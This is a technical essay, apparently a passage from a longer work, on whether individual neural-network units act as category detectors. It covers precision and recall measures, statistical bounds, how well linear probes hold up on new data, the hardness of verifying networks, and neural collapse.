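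Gale and colleagues suggest, as a reasonable minimum standard, that an object detector should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold, meaning that its recall and precision are both above 50%. They leave open whether someone could defend a lower standard. For monarchs, a unit that just reaches this standard would catch 621 of them with at most 620 false alarms among 720,295 other photographs. A unit with a high share of false alarms at the threshold of maximum informedness might still meet both conditions at a stricter threshold.

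### Scores for the output units

One way to check a measure is to apply it to units already known to separate a category. AlexNet has an output unit for each of its thousand labels, trained to respond to that label. In the 2019 paper, the output unit for goldfinches had a recall at perfect precision of only 8.4%, about the same as the best hidden unit, even though AlexNet had correctly labelled every goldfinch image used in the measurement.

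This is possible because AlexNet labels a photograph by its highest output unit, while recall at perfect precision compares one unit's activations across photographs. Suppose the goldfinch unit reaches 12 on a goldfinch, and no other output unit exceeds 5. On another bird it reaches 14, but the unit for that bird's own label reaches 20. AlexNet labels both correctly, even though the goldfinch unit is more active on the other bird. The final step, called softmax, turns each photograph's outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, so the goldfinch probability is close to 1 for the goldfinch and close to 0 for the other bird. After softmax, the goldfinch unit's recall at perfect precision rises to 95.2%.

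A score of 8% is therefore weaker evidence against a hidden unit than it appears. Output units still scored higher on average, at about 5% before softmax, compared with less than 0.25% in each hidden layer. Almost all goldfinch photographs also activated the goldfinch unit fairly strongly, and more than most other photographs did, whereas the most common activation of unit 1199 on a monarch was zero.

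Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximization, which generates synthetic pictures that activate a unit as strongly as possible so that people can judge what the unit responds to. They showed panels of 100 such pictures to 333 volunteers and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers answered yes for 59.3% of output units, but for only 4.3% of units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6. When viewers of a conv5 panel did agree on an object, it matched the label of the photograph that most activated the unit only 34% of the time, compared with 95% for output units. Generated pictures that look like lighthouses are therefore weak evidence that a hidden unit separates lighthouses from other things.

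### What makes a unit an object detector

The researchers who call hidden units object detectors used a different standard and mostly asked a different question. Zhou and colleagues trained one network to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores, and compared it with a network trained on ImageNet's objects. They wanted to know whether the scene network had learned about objects such as beds and lamps without object labels.

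Online workers saw the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, cut down to the regions that had activated it. They named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that didn't fit. A unit's precision was the share of images that fit the theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Many of these units did not detect objects, since a theme could be "blue" or "vertical lines", but the later layers had more units for objects.

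Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's own labels instead of the workers' themes, which made their test harder in one respect. ImageNet labels individual dog breeds separately, so a unit that responded to every dog and nothing else would score badly against each breed. They found no unit that separated any of AlexNet's thousand labelled classes, but this doesn't rule out units that separate broader categories. The workers' method can instead overstate how well a unit separates a category, because they chose each category after seeing what activated the unit, and nobody checked how many other lamps failed to activate the "lamp" unit.

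*Network Dissection* avoids part of this problem by using a fixed list of concepts and outlines of where each one appears. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If the active region and the object each cover 1% of all locations, an IoU of 0.04 means that about 8% of each overlaps the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that even the best example units reach an IoU of at most 0.3.

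The cut-off is still well above chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 1% of locations would have an expected overlap of about 0.005, an eighth of the cut-off. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also defends the choice by pointing out that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That is a good reason to use the cut-off for comparing networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit detects buses.

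Gale and colleagues took the unit with the highest IoU for buses in each of three networks and tested it on whole ImageNet photographs, counting school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses as buses. Each unit's average activation was clearly higher on buses, but precision among the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly was 0.00, 0.27 and 0.53 in the three networks. The labels may explain some of the low precision, because a photograph labelled "traffic light" can also contain a bus, but they seem unlikely to explain a score of zero.

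In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared the strongest 1% of each unit's activations with 1,825 concepts in VGG-16, a network trained to sort images into 365 kinds of scene. With a cut-off of 4% intersection over union (IoU), the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9%, although the network had never received an airplane label.

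They then tested unit 150 as a classifier of whole ImageNet photographs. A single threshold separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so this corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

That is lower than the 0.82 of unit 1199, which Gale and colleagues say is not a monarch detector. The comparison puts unit 150 at some disadvantage, because its network had trained on a different set of photographs, while AlexNet had trained on ImageNet and was tested only on photographs it had classified correctly. Even so, the two groups could probably agree on the numbers for both units. If unit 150's recall and specificity are both 85.6%, and airplanes make up two of ImageNet's thousand classes, only about one in 85 photographs above the threshold shows an airplane.

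The two groups disagree about how well a unit must perform to count as an object detector. For Bau and colleagues, a detector is a unit whose activation matches a concept much better than chance, and they add evidence that removing such units damages the recognition of particular scenes. For Gale and colleagues, a detector should let an observer tell from its activation alone whether the object is present. Bau and colleagues have good evidence that training on scenes produces units that track objects. But in its ordinary sense, "object detector" suggests something that responds only when the object is present, and Gale and colleagues are right that these units don't meet that standard.

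### Face units in a more recent comparison

Measures still disagree about how many units are selective. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four ways of identifying face-selective units in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One measure, an index that requires a unit to respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to other things, flagged up to 20% of the units in a layer. The other three flagged at most 3%.

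In that comparison, an individual unit is one position in a channel's grid. When Lado and Dobs reduced each grid to one number, a different measure, d′ (d-prime), flagged the most channels, up to 35%. d′ is the difference between the two mean activations divided by their typical spread. Lado and Dobs found fewer selective channels when they averaged each grid than when they took its maximum.

A unit can meet any of the four criteria without coming close to separating faces from other pictures. The d′ criterion was 0.65, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68 and a maximum informedness of about 0.25 if activations on faces and on other pictures both follow bell curves of equal width. The other two measures are significance tests of whether a preference for faces is larger than chance would produce, so even a tiny preference passes with enough pictures.

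Lado and Dobs then trained a classifier on each measure's set of 96 channels to tell 100 people's faces apart. Accuracy was much the same for all four sets, which suggests that the channels chosen by each measure carry useful information about faces. But each classifier combined 96 channels and distinguished faces from one another, so its accuracy doesn't show how well any single channel separates faces from everything else.

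## From the tested inputs to all inputs

A search over two lists of photographs can prove that a unit separates those photographs, but not that it will pick out bicycles in new ones, which is what people usually mean when they call it a bicycle unit. The unit may have separated the lists by luck, or its mistakes may be too rare to show up in lists of that length. It may also respond to something that happens to accompany bicycles in those photographs.

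### How many units pass by luck

Suppose a unit's activations have nothing to do with the category. If a test has *n* inputs and *m* of them belong to the category, any *m* of the inputs are equally likely to be the ones with the highest activations. The number of ways to choose *m* inputs from *n* is

C(*n*, *m*) = *n*! / (*m*! (*n* − *m*)!)

and only one of those choices is the category itself. The unit therefore passes by luck with probability 1/C(*n*, *m*), or less if some activations are tied, because a tie between a member and a non-member can make the unit fail.

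| Members | Others | C(*n*, *m*) | Lucky units expected in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 15 | 15,504 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 184,756 | 5 |
| 5 | 95 | 75 million | 0.01 |
| 20 | 20 | 138 billion | 0.000007 |

The first row uses the same numbers as the earlier bicycle example, where unit A separated three bicycles from three other things. One unrelated unit in twenty would separate them equally well by chance. With 20 photographs on each side, luck is an implausible explanation even for the best of a million units.

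Similarity between units doesn't change the expected number of lucky ones, but it makes them cluster, so most searches find none and a few find dozens. The expected number grows in proportion to the number of categories tested. Relaxing the test raises it much faster. With ten photographs on each side, allowing one miss and one false alarm increases the number of acceptable orderings from 1 to 101, and the expected number of lucky units in a million from 5 to about 550.

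The Jennifer Aniston cell separated seven photographs from 80 others. If its responses were unrelated to the category, the chance of this would be about one in 5.8 billion. The result rules out only that possibility, because anything else the seven photographs had in common could also explain it.

### How often the unit could still be wrong

A unit that misses 5% of bicycles will still catch all the bicycles in a list of ten about 60% of the time. The calculation above doesn't apply to such a unit because it is far from random, but it still doesn't separate bicycles in general from other inputs.

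If a unit misses a share *p* of the category, the chance that it misses none of *n* randomly drawn members is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if the unit makes no mistakes on *n* fresh inputs, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Fresh inputs are independent random draws from the source of interest that nobody used to choose the unit or its threshold. A thousand frames from one video of a bicycle, for example, count as far fewer than a thousand independent draws.

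The bound applies separately to misses and false alarms. If a unit exceeds its threshold on all 300 fresh bicycles and stays below it on 3,000 other photographs, its miss rate is probably below 1% and its false-positive rate below 0.1%. At those rates, precision could still be as low as 63% for a category as rare as the monarchs in the AlexNet test.

The bound is larger if someone picked the unit because it did well on the same inputs. Suppose there are *N* units, all with a threshold fixed in advance. A unit with a true error rate of *ε* gets through *n* inputs without a mistake with probability at most e^(−*εn*), so the chance that any unit that bad gets through is at most *N* e^(−*εn*). Setting this to 5% and solving for *ε* gives

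*ε* = ln(*N* / 0.05) / *n*

With a million units and 10,000 inputs, the bound is 16.8 / 10,000, or 0.17%, compared with 0.03% for a unit chosen beforehand. Trying a hundred preset thresholds for each unit multiplies the number of candidates by a hundred but raises the bound only to 0.21%, because the bound grows with the logarithm of *N*.

Splitting the data is better. If a search on 5,000 of the inputs leaves one unit, and that unit makes no mistakes on the other 5,000, the simple bound applies and gives 0.06%. If the search leaves twenty units and we choose one that makes no mistakes on the second half, *N* is 20 and the bound is 0.12%.

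A single error rate that combines misses and false alarms can be misleading when the category is rare. Monarchs make up 0.17% of the AlexNet photographs, so a unit that missed every monarch and had no false alarms would have an error rate of only 0.17%. Sampling members and non-members separately and reporting a bound for each error rate avoids this problem.

### A corrected search in TabPFN

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) makes a related correction. The study searched TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using records of visits to a hospital's emergency department. TabPFN had to predict four outcomes, such as whether the patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. The categories were diagnostic codes, and the search covered 192 units in each of 12 layers, or 2,304 in all.

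The search gives each pairing of a unit and a code two scores. The first starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the code applies:

surprisal = −ln(share of units with at least as much mutual information about the code)

The best of the 2,304 units for a code scores ln 2,304, or 7.74, and the worst scores 0. The second score is the share of a unit's total surprisal that comes from one code:

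selectivity = surprisal for this code / sum of the unit's surprisals for all codes

A unit that ranks near the top for transport accidents and near the bottom for every other code has a selectivity close to 1.

If no unit had a special relation to any code, a selectivity of *s* or more would occur with probability (1 − *s*)^(*C* − 1), where *C* is the number of codes. For surprisal, the corresponding probability is the share of units inside the logarithm. Knauer and Rodner take the smaller of the two probabilities and multiply it by 2*NC*, because they compute two scores for each of *N* units and *C* codes. This is a Bonferroni correction, a standard and cautious way to allow for many tests. After it, surprisal can't reach significance by itself, because even the best unit for a code has a probability of 1/*N*, which the correction turns into 2*C*, and any value above 1 counts as 1. Significance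 therefore effectively depends on selectivity, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge.

For each task they report the pair with the best combination of the two scores:

| Outcome to predict | Diagnostic code | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
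| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are significant. The highest selectivity was 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner report finding no grandmother cells, which are units that respond almost exclusively to one concept.

Even the significant results are weak evidence that a unit separates the patients who have a code from those who don't. Surprisal compares units with one another, so the best unit for a code scores 7.74 however poorly it separates those patients. The *p*-values also assume that units and codes are independent, which Knauer and Rodner list as a limitation. I expect units in the same layer to violate this assumption routinely.

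### What a quick find suggests about a cell

Neuroscientists can't easily add pictures to the contrast set, because a patient will look at only so many. But when they quickly find a picture that triggers a cell, they can infer, as Quian Quiroga and colleagues did, that the cell probably has other triggers.

Waydo and colleagues estimated the number of triggers by assuming that all cells had the same average response rate. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) reports that a single rate fits later, more detailed recordings extremely badly, but that a model with two groups of cells fits the hippocampus data well. About 7% of the cells respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 93% to only 0.1%. If people recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell in the first group responds to between 260 and 780 of them, and each cell in the second to between 10 and 30.

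One session isn't enough to tell the two groups of cells apart reliably. Sessions included an average of 97 different people and objects, and on these figures about one in seven of the cells that responded to exactly one of them would belong to the more responsive group.

Magyar and Collins argue that even 0.1% is too high for cells with one concept each, given that a brain probably stores hundreds of thousands of concepts. Their formula is

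response rate = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

With 300,000 concepts and a rate of 0.1%, the product in the brackets is 300. A cell could then have a single concept only if each picture activated about 300 concepts. A picture probably does activate some concepts beyond what it shows. For example, a picture of Lisa Kudrow might bring back a memory of *Friends*, and the "Aniston cell" might respond to that memory. But 300 concepts per picture seems like a lot.

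The same reasoning applies to a unit found in an artificial network using a few hundred photographs. But there is little need to estimate how many other triggers the unit has, because it is easy to run another million photographs through the network.

### Categories that coincide in the test

Testing more inputs helps only if they include the right kinds of input. Suppose *X* contains harmful requests to a chatbot, such as "How can I kill a person?", and *Y* contains ordinary requests, such as a request for health tips. A unit that responds to harmful intent separates the two lists, and so does a unit that responds to alarming words. The two units differ on "How can I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program.

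Adding a million more health questions to *Y* would reduce the bound on the false-positive rate to three in a million, and both units would still pass. The bound is correct for requests from that source, but it doesn't apply to questions from programmers. To tell whether a unit responds to harm or to alarming words, someone has to think of inputs that contain one without the other.

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this effect, which they called an interpretability illusion. They looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons and directions in the language model BERT. A neuron or direction could appear to encode one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another.

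### How linear probes hold up on new data

Most of the recent evidence concerns linear probes rather than single units. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests in four language models. The training set, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and deliberately uses the same alarming words in both. Tsatsos then tested the probes on 1,319 prompts from another collection that sound harmful but are benign. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of them as harmful, so they were still responding partly to how harmful a prompt sounds, despite the design of the training set.

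Changing the network mattered much less. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to later models trained from the original four, the probes' AUROC on the new prompts changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Probes for truth have a similar weakness. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that these probes fail on statements as simple as negations, perhaps because they detect features that merely accompanied truth in the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also struggle with long texts and multi-turn conversations.

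A probe can fail on new data even though the layer still carries the information. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes could partly separate a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones when the training and test data came from the same task, but this separation mostly disappeared when the training data came from a different task. Probes trained on each task separately could still do well, so the information remained but the relation between activations and correctness had changed. Similarly, a unit could stop separating a category on new inputs while another direction in its layer still separates it.

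Sometimes the new inputs themselves are harder. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of the variation in two statistical quantities a probe can predict. On shifted data, the share fell from 0.64 to 0.40 for one quantity and to 0.34 for the other. The paper points out that the network's representation may have become worse, or the new data may contain less information about the quantities. Either could also explain why a bicycle unit might do badly on blurred photographs.

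Some probes remain useful on new kinds of input. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for errors in which a language model mixes up details from its prompt. Without retraining, the probe predicted these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, whether the test introduced new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference. With two of these changes at once, it did better in five of the six. The probe's own accuracy may still have fallen, since these results only compare it with the model's confidence.

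Single units might be somewhat more robust than probes, because a probe has thousands of adjustable weights that can fit quirks of the training examples, while a search only chooses among existing units. That advantage disappears if the chosen unit responds to the wrong category. For example, a unit that responds to alarming words will still fail on the Python question.

### Guarantees for every possible input

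A guarantee that covers inputs nobody has tried must come from the network's weights. Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of the all-inputs search as an open problem, and no one seems to have published an answer since. But there are results on the smaller task of proving that a given unit stays below a given threshold *t* throughout a region of inputs. A region is the set of all inputs that satisfy certain linear constraints, such as all images with every pixel within 0.01 of its value in a given photograph.

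This is a case of neural network verification. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines the general problem as deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. One can apply this to a hidden unit by removing everything above the unit and treating it as the output. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) also allows constraints on hidden units directly. Any input in the region that brings the unit to *t* is a counterexample, and certifying the unit means proving that no such input exists.

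Katz and colleagues use a puzzle called 3-SAT to show that verification is NP-complete. The puzzle has a row of switches, each on (1) or off (0), and a list of clauses. Each clause names three switch positions, such as "switch 1 on, switch 4 off, switch 7 on", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every clause.

A small network can check a setting. For each clause, a hidden unit computes max(0, 1 − *s*), where *s* is the number of the clause's three positions that hold. The result is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it is satisfied. With *n* clauses, a unit *v* in the next layer then computes

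*A*ᵥ = max(0, *n* − number of failed clauses)

This reaches *n* exactly when the setting solves the puzzle, so certifying that *v* always stays below *n* means proving that the puzzle has no solution. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, and checking a billion of them per second would take 40 trillion years. Much faster methods exist for many puzzles, but no known method is fast for all of them.

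This argument has a gap, because a region contains fractions as well as zeros and ones. If every switch is set to one half, *s* is 1.5 for every clause, and *v* reaches *n* even if the puzzle has no solution. Katz and colleagues add units to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. A simple fix is to subtract *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) from *v*'s total for every switch *x*. This amount is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so *v* reaches *n* only when the switches solve the puzzle.

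Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, which covers the case of one unit. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness even for networks that take one number as input and have three units per layer.

The argument extends to the search itself if *X* and *Y* are both regions. We add an input *z* that is 1 throughout *X* and 0 throughout *Y*, with enough weight in *v* that *v* always reaches *n* on *X*. If the threshold is *n* and there are at least two clauses, no hidden unit can reach it, because none exceeds 1. A search for one separating unit therefore succeeds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Other ways of describing *X* and *Y* could give a different answer.

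These are worst cases, and verification sometimes works in practice. If we know which ReLUs are active and which output zero, the network is linear and standard methods solve the problem quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ such combinations. The Reluplex method avoids considering most of them. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of networks of that size, built for a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. One property they tested has the same form as half of the separation condition: if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500. The region is easy to write down because only five numbers describe the situation in the air.

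Nobody can write down linear constraints that pick out photographs of bicycles. A region that includes every possible image is almost entirely noise, and a unit could fail on noise that no camera would produce. Limiting the guarantee to realistic images requires a second model to decide which images are realistic, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model. The limit can also make an easy problem hard. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Finding a set of pixels that fixes the tree's answer, and from which no pixel can be removed, takes polynomial time if every possible image counts but is NP-hard if only realistic images count.

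## When a separating unit must exist and when it need not

A network that labels every photograph correctly must tell dogs from everything else, but it may not have a single unit that is high on dogs and low on the rest. The obvious candidate is the output unit for "dog", because training pushes it up on dogs and down on other things. But even an output unit can fail to separate its category from the rest, as AlexNet's goldfinch output did.

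### Correct labels without a separating output unit

Because a classifier only compares outputs within a photograph, the same failure can occur with just two output units:

| Photograph | Dog output | Cat output | Label chosen | Dog probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 2 | Dog | 0.95 |
| Cat | 6 | 9 | Cat | 0.05 |

The network labels both photographs correctly, but no threshold on its dog output separates the dog from the cat. The cat output does separate these two photographs, but it would also fail if we added a second dog that scored 12 for dog and 10 for cat. The network would still label all three photographs correctly.

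If a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and labels every input correctly, a threshold of one half on its softmax dog probability separates the dogs from the cats. That probability is 1 / (1 + e^(cat − dog)), where cat and dog are the outputs before softmax, so it is above one half exactly when the dog output is higher than the cat output.

With three or more classes, the repair may fail because the winning label can have a probability below one half. Suppose a dog photograph gets 0.40 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.25 for fox, while a cat photograph gets 0.45 for dog, 0.50 for cat and 0.05 for fox. Both labels are correct, but the dog probability is again higher on the cat photograph. If the correct label has a probability above one half on every photograph, the softmax outputs separate all the classes, because the dog probability, for example, is then above one half on dogs and below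 it on everything else.

Long training tends to make every softmax output separate its class on the training photographs. Most classifiers train by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is −ln(probability of the correct label). A photograph whose correct label has a probability of one half or less adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total. So if the total loss is below 0.69, every correct label has a probability above one half, and every softmax output separates its class. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers until the loss was below 0.00001. If that is the average over the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, the total is below 0.5 and the softmax outputs separate all ten classes.

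A low loss doesn't guarantee that the scores before softmax separate the categories. Multiplying every score in the table by ten reduces the loss on each photograph from 0.05 to almost nothing, but the dog output is still higher on the cat (60) than on the dog (50).

### Far more subsets than units

A network has many units besides its outputs, so perhaps every category has a separating unit somewhere. A simple count rules this out.

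Take *n* inputs and rank them by one unit's activation. Depending on the threshold, the unit picks out the top input, the top two, and so on up to the top *n* − 1. If we also accept units that are low on the category, the bottom of the ranking provides another *n* − 1 subsets. *N* units can therefore pick out at most

2*N*(*n* − 1)

subsets, leaving aside the empty set and the full set. This bound is a standard one for decision stumps, which are rules that compare a single number with a threshold, and it appears in *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (2022). The inputs have 2ⁿ subsets in total, which grows much faster:

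| Inputs | Most subsets a million units can pick out | All subsets | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million | 100% |
| 30 | 58 million | 1.07 billion | 5% |
| 50 | 98 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 11 million |
| 100 | 198 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 6 × 10²¹ |

A million units can pick out every subset of 22 suitably chosen inputs, but any set of 23 inputs has at least one subset that no unit picks out. These numbers follow from a formula in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Axis-Parallel Cuts* (Gey, 2012) for rules that use only one side of the threshold, as the definition of a separating unit does.

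The proof counts subsets that contain about half the inputs. There are 1,352,078 ways to choose 11 inputs from 23. Each unit has only one "top 11", so a million units cover at most a million of these subsets and miss at least 352,078. If units that are low on the category also count, each unit has a "bottom 11" as well, and the limit rises to 23 inputs.

Adding units helps very little, because doubling their number raises the limit by only about one input. Picking out every subset of 100 inputs would take about 10²⁹ units. These figures are a best case, in which the units' rankings of the inputs overlap as little as possible, but many units in a real network rank inputs similarly. Directions are much more flexible. Gey notes that the limit for half-spaces, which are directions with a threshold, is one more than the number of units.

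However, nearly all of these subsets are arbitrary collections that nobody would look for a unit to separate, such as three dogs, a kettle and a bridge. A million units are enough for several per noun in a large dictionary. The count therefore refutes the claim that every possible category has a separating unit, but not the claim that every named category has one.

### A hidden layer with no unit for a simple category

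A small example refutes the claim for hidden layers even when the category is simple and the network is perfect. Let *a* be 1 if a photograph shows a dog and 0 if not, and let *b* be 1 if the scene is outdoors and 0 if not. A hidden layer has two units, *u*₁ = *a* + *b* and *u*₂ = *b*:

| Photograph | *a* | *b* | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₁ − *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
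| Dog outdoors | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No dog, indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No dog, outdoors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit produces 1 both on the indoor dog and on the outdoor scene without a dog, so no threshold on it separates dogs from the rest. The second unit responds only to outdoor scenes. But *u*₁ − *u*₂ equals *a*, so an output unit that computes this difference detects dogs without error. No activation in the layer is negative, so the example also works with ReLUs.

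The failure can also occur without a tie. If the first unit is *a* + 2*b* instead, it produces 2 on the outdoor scene without a dog and 1 on the indoor dog. The next layer can still recover *a* by subtracting 2*u*₂ from the first unit's output.

Building separating units into a network is just as easy. Hui and colleagues describe how to add layers to a trained classifier so that the last hidden layer has one unit per class, which is 1 if the network chooses that class and 0 otherwise. If the network's labels are always correct, each of these units separates its class. So two networks can give the same answer to every input when only one of them has separating units in its last hidden layer. We can't tell from accuracy which of the two we have, because that depends on how training has arranged the activations.

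### An arrangement that forces separating units to exist

Suppose the units in a layer are ReLUs, so no activation is negative. Suppose also that all dog photographs produce exactly the same list of activations, or vector, and that the same is true of every other class. Finally, suppose that no class's vector is all zeros and that the vectors are orthogonal. This means that if we multiply the vectors of any two classes unit by unit, the products add up to zero:

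*d*₁*c*₁ + *d*₂*c*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*c*ₙ = 0

Here the *d*'s are the activations on dogs and the *c*'s are those on cats. None of the products can be negative, so they add up to zero only if each one is zero. Therefore no unit is active on both dogs and cats, and the same argument applies to dogs and any other class. The dog vector is not all zeros, so at least one unit is active on dogs. That unit is zero on every other class, which makes it a separating unit for dogs.

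For example, the vectors might be (3, 1, 0, 0) for dogs, (0, 0, 2, 0) for cats and (0, 0, 0, 4) for cars. Dogs have two separating units, and cats and cars have one each. The argument still works if the dog photographs produce different positive multiples of one vector, such as (3, 1, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 0, 0). It requires at least as many units as classes, so it can't apply to a layer that stores more features than it has units (superposition).

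Orthogonality doesn't guarantee a separating unit if activations can be negative. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are orthogonal, but each unit has its highest value on at least two of the four classes, so no unit separates one class from the rest.

If activations can't be negative, a class can be guaranteed a separating unit even when the vectors aren't perfectly orthogonal. When every class's vector is scaled to length 1, the sum of products for two classes is their cosine, which is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they are identical. If the cosines between dogs and all the other classes add up to less than 1, dogs must have a separating unit in the scaled layer. If dogs had no such unit, each unit active on dogs would be at least as active on some other class, so the cosines would add up to at least the dog vector's product with itself, which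 is 1. With ten classes, it is enough for every cosine to be below 1/9, and with a thousand, below about 0.001.

### Neural collapse

Training can bring networks close to part of this arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network labels almost every training photograph correctly. They trained 480 networks, using three kinds of architecture, seven image collections and many learning rates, and measured the activations in the last hidden layer.

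As training went on, the activations on photographs of the same class moved closer to the class's average. With the average over all classes subtracted, the class averages approached equal lengths, and the angles between them approached the widest equal angles possible. This arrangement is a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. The output weights for each class lined up with the class's average, and the network came to pick the class whose average was nearest to the input's activations. Papyan and colleagues call this process neural collapse.

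Neural collapse doesn't guarantee separating units, even with ReLUs. Here is a layer in which four classes have collapsed completely:

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The average over the classes is (1, 1, 1), and subtracting it leaves the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Yet every unit is equally active on two classes, so no class has a separating unit. Orthogonal vectors of equal length also form a simplex after we subtract their average, but with ReLUs they guarantee separating units. So we can't tell from a simplex alone whether the units separate the classes.

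### Why training might produce the orthogonal form

Much of the theory uses a simplification called the unconstrained features model, which treats the activations in the last hidden layer as numbers that training can set freely and ignores the layers that produce them. Its predictions depend on the details of training. With cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights, every best solution is a simplex, according to *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021). *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) describes a proof that all the best solutions are orthogonal in a version of the model without added constants in the output layer. Neither result guarantees separating units unless the activations are also non-negative.

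Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023) add that condition in *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*. The supervised contrastive loss is lower when a network gives photographs of the same class similar activations and photographs of different classes dissimilar ones. Kini and colleagues scale every activation vector to length 1. Because the vectors are non-negative, the cosine between any two is between 0 and 1. They prove that the loss is lowest exactly when the cosine is 1 for every pair from the same class and 0 for every pair from different classes. At this minimum, every class must have a separating unit, however many photographs it has. This proof also treats the activations as free, so it doesn't show that a real network will reach the minimum.

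Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, drop that simplification and follow the training of an actual network with one hidden layer, which starts with very small weights and learns in infinitely small steps. They prove that, under some further assumptions, its activations approach the orthogonal form, with photographs of the same class producing different multiples of one vector.

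In their account of the two-class case, the weights into each hidden unit turn towards the inputs of one class early in training, while the weights are still tiny. By the end of this phase, the units that are active on one class are inactive on the other. Later training moves the activations within each class towards a single direction.

The proof assumes that if we multiply any two inputs number by number and add up the products, the total is positive when the inputs belong to the same class and negative when they don't. With data like this, a unit that used one dog photograph as its weights would already separate the dogs. So the theorem shows that training finds separating units when they are easy to find, but we can conclude little from it about categories that need many layers to recognise. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, but report that simple real data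 approximately satisfies it and leads to similar results.

### How close trained networks come

Kini and colleagues also tested their prediction by training networks with the contrastive loss and a ReLU added to the final layer, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and three collections of photographs. The spread within each class became negligible, and the class averages approached the orthogonal form even when some classes had a hundred times as many examples as others. Without the ReLU, or with cross-entropy loss, the arrangement changed as the class sizes became more unequal.

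This is probably the best evidence that ordinary training can produce a layer in which every class has a separating unit, but it is indirect. Kini and colleagues measured the overall distance from the orthogonal form, which can be small even if a few pairs of classes still share units. Averages can also hide exceptions, since one photograph of a dog that fails to activate the dog units breaks strict separation but barely affects the average spread of 5,000 such photographs.

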